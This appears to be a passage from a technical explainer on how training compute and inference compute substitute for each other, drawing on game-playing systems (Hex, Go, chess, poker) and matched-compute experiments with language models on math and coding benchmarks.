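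These comparisons are between equal percentage increases, which may require very different amounts of compute. To set a budget, a developer can divide compute between the inputs in proportion to the percentage improvement each brings for the same percentage increase. In the example, sampling should receive about 23 times as much compute as training (2 divided by 0.087). If sampling already receives more than that, the next unit of compute should go to training, even though a given percentage increase in candidates still brings a far larger improvement.

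All of this assumes a perfect judge. At zero temperature, a system with unlimited candidates picks one that matches the judge's answer exactly, so its error equals the judge's. Suppose the candidates are centred on the truth with standard deviation s, so a single random candidate has an expected squared error of s². Picking from unlimited candidates raises this to 4s² if the judge is off by 2s, but lowers it to s²/4 if the judge is off by s/2.

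With a poor judge, the error can therefore rise once the number of candidates passes an optimum. Raising the temperature limits the damage because the system follows the judge less strictly, but it also wastes much of a good judge's information. At a high enough temperature, extra data can reduce the error more than extra candidates, even when the judge is perfect. Halder and Pehlevan also found that at temperatures above zero, the best judge is slightly wrong in the direction that offsets the system's own bias.

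They looked for the same patterns in small open language models on GSM8K. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and Mistral-7B judged them, there was a best number of candidates and a best temperature. A more detailed prompt for the judge lowered the best temperature, as the theory predicts for a stronger judge. When a specialized model graded each reasoning step, errors fell roughly as a power of k, but the exponent was not 2. The general version of the theory allows other exponents, depending on how densely the candidates cover the area around the right answer.

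These experiments test the predictions about judges but not the trade-off with training data. Testing the trade-off would require models trained on different amounts of data, all with the same judge. The analogy is also loose, because sampling from a bell curve eventually produces candidates near the truth, while a language model may never produce the right proof. Many answers are also either right or wrong, so coming close has no value.

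### Reasoning as a search for skills

In regression an attempt is a single number, but a language model can also use extra compute to continue one line of reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models such reasoning as a walk among skills. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. Each step succeeds with probability q, which is the chance that the language model chooses the next required skill multiplied by the chance that it applies that skill correctly. Every step uses the same number of tokens. A failed step makes no progress but doesn't undo any, and the walk stops when the task is complete.

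The probability of finishing within t steps is then the probability of at least m successes in t independent tries, and the average number of steps needed is m/q. With m = 5 and q = 0.2, a model finishes within 25 steps 58% of the time and within 50 steps 98% of the time. If more training doubles q to 0.4, it finishes within 25 steps 99% of the time, so doubling q helps about as much as doubling the number of steps. However well trained the model is, it needs at least m steps unless it has learned more advanced skills that each replace several simple ones, which a fuller version of the theory allows.

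For the joint budget, the team links q to training through the Chinchilla loss formula. A lower loss gives a higher chance of success per step, following an S-shaped curve. The problem is then to choose the model size, amount of training data and tokens per task that maximize average success within a fixed compute budget for training and lifetime inference combined.

The success formula is exact, but the team finds the best split between training and inference compute numerically. That split depends on how much q rises with N. If a step takes w tokens, finishing a task takes 2N·w·m/q FLOP on average, so a larger model saves inference compute only if q grows by a larger factor than N.

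We can compare the 10-billion-parameter example model with a 3.2-billion-parameter model trained with a tenth of the compute. If the larger model has a q of 0.4, tasks need five skills, and each step takes 25 tokens, then the larger model uses 6.3 × 10¹² FLOP per task.

| q of the smaller model | Its FLOP per task | Tasks before the larger model's extra training pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 × 10¹² | never |
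| 0.1 | 7.9 × 10¹² | 6.5 billion |
| 0.02 | 4.0 × 10¹³ | 325 million |

The values of q are invented, but the pattern is general. The compute saved at inference exceeds the extra training compute soonest on tasks whose individual steps are very hard for the smaller model, and it may never do so on tasks where the smaller model already does fairly well.

In simulations, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues found that a larger number of tasks shifts the best split towards training. Curves of equal accuracy were nearly straight on logarithmic axes, as Jones found for Hex. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters rose above 20 as the budget grew. Models held to a ratio of 20 used a larger share of compute for inference but were less accurate. The simulations used hypothetical parameter values, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

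In the theory, one long chain is the best use of the inference budget when q is high. When q is low, it is better to try several continuations at each step and keep a successful one, partly because attention makes long chains require a lot of compute. If attention accounts for most of the compute and q is very small, four branches make a five-skill task about 32 times as likely to succeed as a single chain with the same compute.

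With suitable parameters, the simulated accuracy resembles that of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), on the mathematics competition AIME. Accuracy rises by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles. This is weak support for the theory, because other theories could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the theory more strictly with puzzles that have a known number of steps. They could estimate q from short puzzles for several checkpoints of one model, then predict each checkpoint's success rate on longer puzzles at each token limit.

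Such a test would probably show a weakness in the assumption that mistakes do no lasting harm, because real models can build on an early error or lose track of a long argument. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a failed first step ruins the whole chain. Longer reasoning then has no value, and the entire budget should go to separate attempts. The theory also assumes a perfect check after every step when it compares branches. The joint calculations leave out the compute used by attention, so they understate how much compute long reasoning needs.

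## Experiments with board games

Solvable models can predict that training and inference compute substitute for each other, but finding the rate requires experiments. Board games suit such experiments because researchers can lengthen or shorten a program's search without retraining it, and can measure its strength precisely from the results of many games.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which chess players use for tournaments, turns game results into a number for each player. If one player is rated d points above another, then

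expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. A lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow in proportion to compute^α, each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 400α points.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from separate tournaments cannot be compared. The rating system also assumes that if player A beats player B and B beats player C, then A will beat C, which does not hold in rock-paper-scissors.

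### How AlphaZero searches and learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the subject of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), extends the method of AlphaGo Zero to games other than Go. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure:

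1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the move's average result so far, and a bonus for moves that the network favours but the program has seldom tried, as in expert iteration.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once.
3. The program adds the evaluation to the averages of all the moves that led there, then returns to the first step.

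After a set number of rounds of search, the program plays a move it has tried often. Each round adds one position, or node, to the tree and takes one pass through the network, so inference compute is roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the compute for one pass. With a single node, the program plays the move the network ranks highest.

Training is a form of expert iteration in which the program searches before every move of its practice games and the network also learns to predict the winner. Nearly all the training compute goes into playing these games. In the runs for *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), the network made about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass.

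### The Hex experiment

Jones used AlphaZero to train about 200 models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. To anchor the ratings, Jones also had the best snapshots play a version of MoHex that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. They matched MoHex, and Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero.

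At first every snapshot used a search of 64 nodes. For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any snapshot achieved. On every board, this rating stayed at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. In the rising range, the Elo formula implies that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70% of the time, which Jones rounds to two thirds. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

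Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 node to 512. More search raised a snapshot's rating along an S-shaped curve that eventually leveled off. For each of several target ratings, Jones found the smallest combinations of training and inference compute that reached it. On logarithmic axes, these combinations lay on roughly straight lines. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about fifteen, until the search was down to a single node.

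Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, the rule for moving along a line is

new inference compute = old inference compute × (old training / new training)^1.18

Doubling the training compute therefore cuts the compute per move by a factor of about 2.3. One network that reached perfect play on the 9×9 board had half a million parameters, and Jones counts a pass through it as about 500,000 FLOP. Suppose a copy trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP reaches some rating with a 32-node search.

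| Training compute (FLOP) | Nodes per move | Inference compute per move (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 480 | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 10¹⁶ | 32 | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 | 10⁶ |

The copy with a tenth of the training takes 9 × 10¹⁵ fewer FLOP to train but uses 2.2 × 10⁸ more on every move, so it uses less total compute over the first 40 million moves. The table can't be extended much in either direction, because with 10¹⁴ FLOP of training the network would need 7,200 nodes, far more than Jones tried, and with more than 10¹⁷ there is almost no search left to remove. For a network of fixed size, going from 1 to 512 nodes makes up for about a 200-fold cut in training.

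### Why a little search can replace so much training

In the table, about 200 million FLOP on a move can replace 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP of training. Jones was surprised at first that so little compute could be a substitute. Jones's eventual explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that may come up. Amortized computation is worthwhile only after many queries for the same reason.

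It explains why the two amounts differ so much, but not why the lines are straight or why the factor is fifteen. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Jones about a very simple game in which compute has nearly the same effect on strength. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins exactly two thirds of the time. A Hex program may similarly pick the best from a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

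### Go and chess with and without search

The effect of search is just as large in Go, a much harder game, with much larger networks. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Its network alone, without search, had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. But training had made the network alone almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the program that defeated the European champion in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 when it searched on 176 graphics processors.

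An earlier AlphaGo Zero with a network half as deep ran 1,600 rounds of search in 0.4 seconds, so the deeper network probably ran 10,000 to 20,000 in five seconds. On that estimate, each tenfold increase in search added about 500 points. The Hex figures imply about 425 (500 divided by 1.18). Silver and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for networks with different amounts of training, so their result shows how much search helps but not how much training it can replace.

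Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to move all of the search in chess into training in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, evaluated 15.3 billion moves from human games for 50 milliseconds each, which would take one processor 24 years. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million parameters learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best. The team ran a tournament that included two other programs, each with and without its search.

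| Player | One pass per move | One pass per legal move (about 30) | Search with 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | not applicable | 2,299 | not applicable |

The transformer scored 2,299, which was 171 points below AlphaZero with search and 412 below the transformer's teacher. Versions with 9 million and 136 million parameters scored 2,025 and 2,259, so the last doubling in size added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

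The transformer replaces search with a larger network but uses about as much inference compute as AlphaZero. It processes 79 tokens for each of about 30 legal moves, which takes about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP to choose a move by the 2N rule. AlphaZero's network is a tenth of the size but applies most of its parameters to each of the 64 squares, so 400 passes through it take roughly as much compute.

The transformer reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. This may be because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. It also had trouble finishing games, because it could keep switching plans when several moves were winning. The team therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win. A short search would have solved this problem, because it shows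 which move wins soonest.

Better network design can replace some of the extra compute. Ruoss and colleagues report that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which the Leela team adapted to chess, beat their own networks of similar size while using fewer FLOP. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Leela's BT4 network plays at grandmaster level with one pass per move. The strongest engines still search, however. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela on a computer chess list in April 2026. These ratings aren't comparable with those from the tournament above.

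### The poker comparison

The largest exchange rate between inference compute and training compute comes from poker. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in a 2024 TED talk, *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*. According to VoiceTube's transcript, Brown said that letting a program think for 20 seconds in a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. If both factors applied separately, training compute would increase ten billion times, but Brown's restatement a moment later suggests a single factor of 100,000.

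In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) traces the underlying chart to Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). Poker programs of that time prepared a plan in advance for a simplified game, in which they grouped similar hands into "buckets" and played all the hands in a bucket identically. Using more buckets made the plan finer. During play, the program could then work out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it had reached. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than the best strategy would. They measured it in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand, and lower is better.

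| Poker variant | Buckets | Prepared plan alone | With their most refined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small game, search was worth about as much as 150 times more buckets. In turn hold'em, it was worth far more than 100 times as many. Extrapolating from the last tenfold increase in turn hold'em, from 2,000 buckets to 20,000, gives a value of about 200,000 times, but no such plan could exist, because one with only 2,800 times more buckets would already treat every hand separately. Brown's figure of 100,000 is therefore a statement about the size of the effect, and much weaker evidence for a rate than Jones's measured lines.

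Search can also make play worse in poker, because players can't see each other's cards. The right play depends on which hands the opponent is likely to hold, which in turn depends on how the opponent would have acted earlier. In the large game with 30,000 buckets, a simple search that assumes the opponent has followed the prepared plan raised exploitability from 41 to 397. The refined methods avoid this by accounting for what the opponent could have gained elsewhere in the game.

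Later poker programs needed much less training than Libratus, which beat four professionals in 2017. Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, puts Libratus's training at 3 million core-hours, or about $100,000. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 after training that cost under $150. Pluribus used a form of search that needed less compute, but its training algorithm was also better, so the difference can't be attributed to search alone.

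### Later studies of AlphaZero

Jones's slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in training didn't hold in two other games. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, strength grew as compute^0.55, or 220 points per tenfold increase. They calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data and don't know why it is higher. The reason could be the games themselves, or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider.

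They also gave fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes the same compute per move, so the smallest could run up to about a hundred times more rounds of search than the largest. Larger networks played better up to a point, then worse, because they could run too few rounds of search. With more compute per move, the best network size was larger. A developer therefore has to balance network size against search even within a fixed inference budget.

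If Neumann and Gros's scaling law holds for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks up to a hundred times too small for their training compute. Neumann and Gros point out that a smaller network is still attractive when time per move is limited. The same argument supports overtraining a language model.

More training compute doesn't always help. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that programs for checkers and the African game Oware improved with network size and then abruptly got worse. Different training settings produced stronger Oware programs, so the original ones had not reached perfect play. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The largest networks became better at these unimportant positions and worse at the openings. An equal-performance curve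 would bend sharply at such a point, since a larger network would need more search to play equally well.

### How games differ from other tasks

All these programs except the poker ones search with an exact simulator. The rules determine the position after every move, so a program that searches twenty moves ahead still computes each resulting position exactly. A language model planning a business or a medical treatment has to predict the consequences of each step, and its predictions can become less accurate the further ahead it plans.

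Every game also ends with a clear result, so AlphaZero can learn from millions of correct labels for who won. This makes its evaluations reliable enough to guide a search. Mathematics problems with checkable answers and programming tasks with good tests have results that are nearly as clear. An essay has no final score, so search would have to rely on an imperfect judge, and more search can then make the result worse.

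Once a program plays perfectly, neither more training nor more search can improve its play. The best 9×9 Hex programs reached this limit, so the straight lines describe a limited range of strength below it. Many questions for language models also have a best possible answer, but a test usually mixes easy questions with ones far beyond the model's ability, and this mixture can make the curve bend.

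The Hex networks were also tiny. The largest training budget on the 9×9 board was about 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the 10-billion-parameter example model. Jones measured the exchange rate on one board size of one game, with the largest search 512 times the size of the smallest.

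## Matched-compute experiments with language models

Language models are too expensive to train at dozens of compute budgets, as Jones did with Hex networks, so researchers usually compare a few existing ones. They give a small model extra inference compute until it uses as many FLOP as a larger model, then compare their scores. Some researchers match total compute, including training, while others match only the compute used to answer questions. Including training favours the small model, because it took less compute to train and can use the difference for inference.

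### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). They ran PaLM 2-S*, a 2023 Google model, on 500 test questions from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. The model could use extra compute in two ways.

One method was to have the model revise its answers. Models of the time rarely managed to correct their mistakes when asked to, so the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The copy then wrote a chain of attempts, with the previous few attempts included in its input each time. Revising turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the team used a verifier to choose the best answer in the chain.

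The other was to search, using a verifier that estimates after each step how likely the solution is to end correctly. In beam search, the model writes many first steps, the search keeps the quarter that the verifier scores highest, and the model continues each of those in four ways. The selection and continuation repeat until the solutions are complete. A simpler method, best-of-N, scores N complete solutions.

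The team measured difficulty by sampling 2,048 answers to each question and sorting the questions into five equal bins by the share of correct answers. A single long chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, and several shorter chains worked best on harder ones. Beam search helped on fairly hard questions, but on easy ones its results got worse as the budget grew, because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly. No method helped much in the hardest bin. Choosing the method by bin matched the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256.

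Snell and colleagues then compared this tuned system with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave one answer by greedy decoding.

### How much extra inference makes the compute equal

Suppose the small model has N parameters and the large one M × N, and both train on D_p tokens. Over its lifetime, the large model writes D_i tokens. The small model may write f times as many, where f makes the totals equal:

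M × (6N·D_p + 2N·D_i) = 6N·D_p + f × 2N·D_i

Dividing by 2N·D_i and writing R for D_i/D_p gives

f = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term reflects that the small model uses M times less compute per token. The second term is the training compute saved, spread over the tokens written. The table gives f for M = 14 at the three values of R that the team tested. It also shows what each R would mean for a model trained on 200 billion tokens, like the 10-billion-parameter example.

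| R | Lifetime tokens | Time at 2 billion tokens a day | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 32 billion | 16 days | 14 + 244 = 258 |
| 0.79 | 158 billion | 79 days | 14 + 49 = 63 |
| 22 | 4.4 trillion | 6 years | 14 + 2 = 16 |

A rarely used model can therefore make hundreds of attempts at each question. With heavy use, the training compute saved per question becomes negligible, and f approaches 14.

### Why difficulty and use decide the winner

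The small model generally won on easy and medium questions and when R was low. The large model generally won on the two hardest bins and when R was high. The pass@k formula shows why. With a perfect verifier, the small model's chance of solving a question would be:

| Chance that one sample is right | 16 samples | 63 samples | 258 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 93% |
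| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 23% |

If each sample has a 10% chance of being correct, even the smallest budget is enough for most questions. At 1%, the result depends on R, and at 0.1%, even 258 samples usually fail. Results with the experiment's learned verifier are worse than these figures because it sometimes rejects a correct answer. A larger model may solve the same question in one attempt if it has learned a technique that the small model lacks.

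Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one. The difficulty bins exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they are based on the small model's success rate. The hardest bin contains questions that the small model gets wrong, including any that the large model answers easily.

The outcome also depends on how the comparison is set up. Only the small model gets extra attempts, and the totals leave out the compute used to estimate difficulty and to train and run the verifier. The large model has more parameters but no more training data. Other studies made different choices on several of these points, which changed their results.

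### When the large model also gets more attempts

Allowing the large model only one answer puts it at a disadvantage, because the first few extra attempts usually help most. A few months before Snell's experiment, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) let models of every size make repeated attempts in *The Larger the Better?*. They tested Code Llama, Meta's family of programming models, on short Python tasks (HumanEval and MBPP) and on harder problems at three levels of difficulty (APPS). A task counted as solved if any attempt passed all its tests. They matched only inference compute, which corresponds to a very large R.

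One attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model took 10.4 times as much compute as one by the 7-billion model, and 5.3 times as much as one by the 13-billion model. In the table, the smaller models use about a quarter less compute than the 70-billion model at each budget.

| Tasks solved (%) | 70B, 1 attempt | 13B, 4 attempts | 70B, 16 attempts | 13B, 64 attempts | 7B, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
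| HumanEval | 46.7 | 56.2 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| MBPP | 57.3 | 62.5 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| APPS, introductory | 22.6 | 23.1 | 52.5 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| APPS, interview | 5.5 | 5.9 | 21.8 | 18.3 | 13.6 |
| APPS, competition | 1.7 | 2.1 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 6.1 |

The 13-billion-parameter model beats a single attempt by the largest model on all five tests. With 16 times the budget, its lead on HumanEval shrinks from almost ten points to less than two, and it falls behind on APPS. Using the remaining quarter of the compute would give it about 85 attempts, which by interpolation would put it ahead on the competition problems but not on the other two difficulty levels.

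The small model matches the large model's score with less compute when the number of attempts it needs to match one attempt by the large model is below the ratio of their compute per attempt. An attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model takes 10.4 times as much compute as one by the 7-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, the smaller model needs about 3.5 attempts to match one by the larger model and about 100 to match sixteen, or about six for each. On the competition problems, it needs about 17 to match one and 450 to match sixteen, or about 28 for each. The smaller model therefore needs more attempts to match each of the larger model's on harder tasks and at higher target scores.

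Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, looked for the best model size at each inference budget. They fine-tuned models from the open Pythia family and tested them on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). Each model sampled several answers and took a vote, weighted by a verifier's scores. Small models did best on small budgets, but their accuracy levelled off sooner. Wu and colleagues fitted the relation between the budget C, in FLOP per question, and the best size N:

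log₁₀ C = 1.19 × log₁₀ N + 2.03

By this formula, if the inference compute budget grows tenfold, the best model is about seven times larger, which leaves compute for only about 1.4 times as many tokens. A developer who can choose any model should therefore use most of any extra inference compute to run a larger one.

Accuracy from voting levels off because the vote converges on the model's most common answer. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Wu and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast.

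### Choosing answers with an answer key

The code results depend on having tests that can identify a correct program. In Hassid's experiment, the same tests were used to pick the answer and to grade it, and programmers writing new code seldom have such a complete set. The team therefore also tried choosing among the 7-billion model's programs without tests, using the probability a language model assigned to each one. At equal running time, this did worse than taking a single greedy answer from a larger model.

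*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown et al., 2024) compared Meta's Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute, drawing up to 10,000 samples per question. The smaller model had higher coverage (pass@k) at every compute budget on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs (MiniF2F), but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming (CodeContests).

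Only the result on formal proofs carries over directly to practice, because a proof checker can confirm which sample is correct. On GSM8K and MATH, computing coverage requires an answer key. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage on MATH from 82.9% to 98.4%. The team also tried three realistic ways of choosing an answer, based on voting and a learned verifier. The largest improvement among these over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The comparison of the two model sizes used coverage, so it does not show which would do better on mathematics without an answer key.

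Tests can also be wrong. Of 122 CodeContests problems that the team checked, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Some successes are therefore partly luck, which favours the system that makes more attempts.

The same study compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug solved 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o. The comparison favors the cheaper model, because a bug counts as solved if any of its five attempts passes the tests, while the stronger models get only one attempt.

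Snell and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing answers with a learned verifier. They still used correct answers to sort questions into bins for the comparison with the larger model, though bins based on the verifier's scores showed similar trends. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter reporting standard. It separates the whole system's performance from measures of what its pool of candidate answers contains, and calls for a compute count that matches the method used.

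### The compute used by the verifier

A verifier that reads every token of an answer also uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. This matters most when the verifier is much larger than the model it checks. Wu and colleagues compared two mathematics models, Llemma 7B and Llemma 34B, and reported that the smaller one needed about half as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Both models used the same 34-billion-parameter verifier. The published FLOP counts equal 2 FLOP per parameter per generated token for the Llemma models alone, so they exclude the verifier's compute.

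Before verification is counted, the 7-billion-parameter model matches the larger model's accuracy with half the compute, but it writes about 2.4 times as many tokens. If the verifier reads each token once, writing and checking a token takes 82 billion FLOP with the smaller model (14 for writing and 68 for checking) and 136 billion with the larger one. The smaller model then needs about 1.5 times as much compute in total as the larger one.

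A better search method saves more compute. Wu and colleagues introduced REBASE, a tree search that generates more continuations of the partial solutions that the verifier rates highly. The table shows their compute figures for the MATH benchmark plus an estimate of the verifier's compute.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Published FLOP | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 256 separate samples | 45.5 | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 59 × 10¹⁴ |
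| 7B, REBASE with 32 samples | 46.8 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 34B, 64 separate samples | 46.7 | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 24 × 10¹⁴ |
| 34B, REBASE with 32 samples | 49.2 | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 14 × 10¹⁴ |

With REBASE, the better search method, the small model matches the large model's ordinary sampling using an eighth of the compute by the published figures, or about a third if the verifier's compute is included. But when the large model also uses REBASE, it scores 2.4 points higher than the small one.

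Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the most extreme claim of this kind in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* They gave small models the best of several search methods and compared them with much larger models that wrote out their reasoning once. The tests were 500 questions from the MATH dataset and the harder AIME 2024 competition.

| Model | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, budget of 512 samples | 72.2 | 10.0 |
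| Llama 3.2 3B, with search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one answer | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, with search | 95.2 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one answer | 97.3 | 79.8 |

The 1-billion-parameter model beats the 405-billion one on MATH by less than a point and loses clearly on AIME. The 3-billion model wins on both, though its lead on AIME is only two questions out of 30. Liu and colleagues estimate that the 3-billion model used 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for inference, against 4.3 × 10¹⁷ for the 405-billion model, and less than 1/200 as much compute for training.

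These figures also exclude the verifiers, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. By the 2N rule, a 7-billion verifier would raise the 3-billion system's inference compute to about 2.4 times that of the 405-billion model, and a 72-billion verifier to about 18 times. If the compute used to train the verifier is left out, the small system would still use less compute in total until it had answered billions of questions, because its training took so much less. Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model as large as the largest verifier, scored 83.8% on MATH with a single answer. A developer who can run a verifier of that size could ask such a model the question instead.

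The training compute figure for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model is similarly incomplete. The model learned from 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek-R1, which took about 80 times as much compute to train as the distilled model. The distilled model takes little compute to train only if the larger model is already available.

Liu and colleagues also ran their search on larger models, which gained less from it. On MATH, search raised Llama 3.2 1B from 26.0% to 66.2%, but Qwen2.5-72B only from 83.8% to 91.8%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% with search, nearly matching the 72B model with search despite being about a tenth of its size. However, both scores are above 90%, which leaves little room for a larger gap to appear on this test.

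*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) gives a formula that counts inference compute more completely. It adds up 2 × parameters × tokens per pass × number of passes for every model used to answer: the generator, the verifier and a controller.

Training the verifier probably matters less. Snell and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per training question and generated 16 continuations from every step of each solution to see how often they ended correctly. With 12,000 questions, and assuming ten steps per solution and 100 tokens per continuation, the continuations total about 3 billion tokens. Generating them with the 10-billion-parameter example model takes 0.5% of its training compute.

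The comparison also leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which is a far larger omission. The estimates used 2,048 samples per question, eight times the small model's allowance of 258 at R = 0.16 and 128 times its allowance of 16 at R = 22. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly. Without any estimate, the system would have to use one method for all questions. If that method were best-of-N, which needed up to four times as many samples for the same score, 258 samples could perform only as well as 65 used with difficulty estimates, and 16 only as well as 4.

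### More parameters or longer training

Snell and colleagues enlarged the model without giving it more text, following the practice of Meta's early Llama models. The Chinchilla rule would divide 14 times as much training compute differently, with about 3.7 times as many parameters and 3.7 times as much text. For the 10-billion-parameter example, the corrected loss formula predicts a loss of 2.01 with this balanced increase, compared with 2.04 when only the size grows. The balanced model would also need only 3.7 times as much compute per token as the small one, instead of 14 times. The matching factor then becomes

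f = 3.7 + 39/R

where R still refers to the small model's training tokens. At R = 0.16, this hardly matters, as f falls from 258 to 247. At R = 22, it falls from 16 to 5.5. A better-designed large model would therefore strengthen the case for training when use is heavy.

*FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), from researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo, varies the length of training instead of the model's size. The team took snapshots during training and looked for the earliest one that, with repeated sampling or a similar method, matched the fully trained model. In the best case, this saved 92% of the training compute with no loss of accuracy.

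The snapshot has as many parameters as the finished model, so its tokens take just as much compute. If stopping early saves a share s of the training compute, the 6ND and 2N approximations give

f = 1 + 3s/R

With s at 92%, the snapshot could generate 18 times as many tokens at R = 0.16 and 4.5 times as many at R = 0.79. At R = 22 it could generate only 1.1 times as many, so with heavy use the compute saved would not cover a second attempt at each question. Stopping training early suits models that developers replace often or use little. Training a smaller model instead also saves compute on every token.

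### Newer comparisons

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, have made extra inference routine since late 2024. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often match models with more than 30 billion while using less inference compute. This extends the earlier findings from many short answers to one long one. But the models also differ in training data and methods, so the long answers may not fully explain the result.

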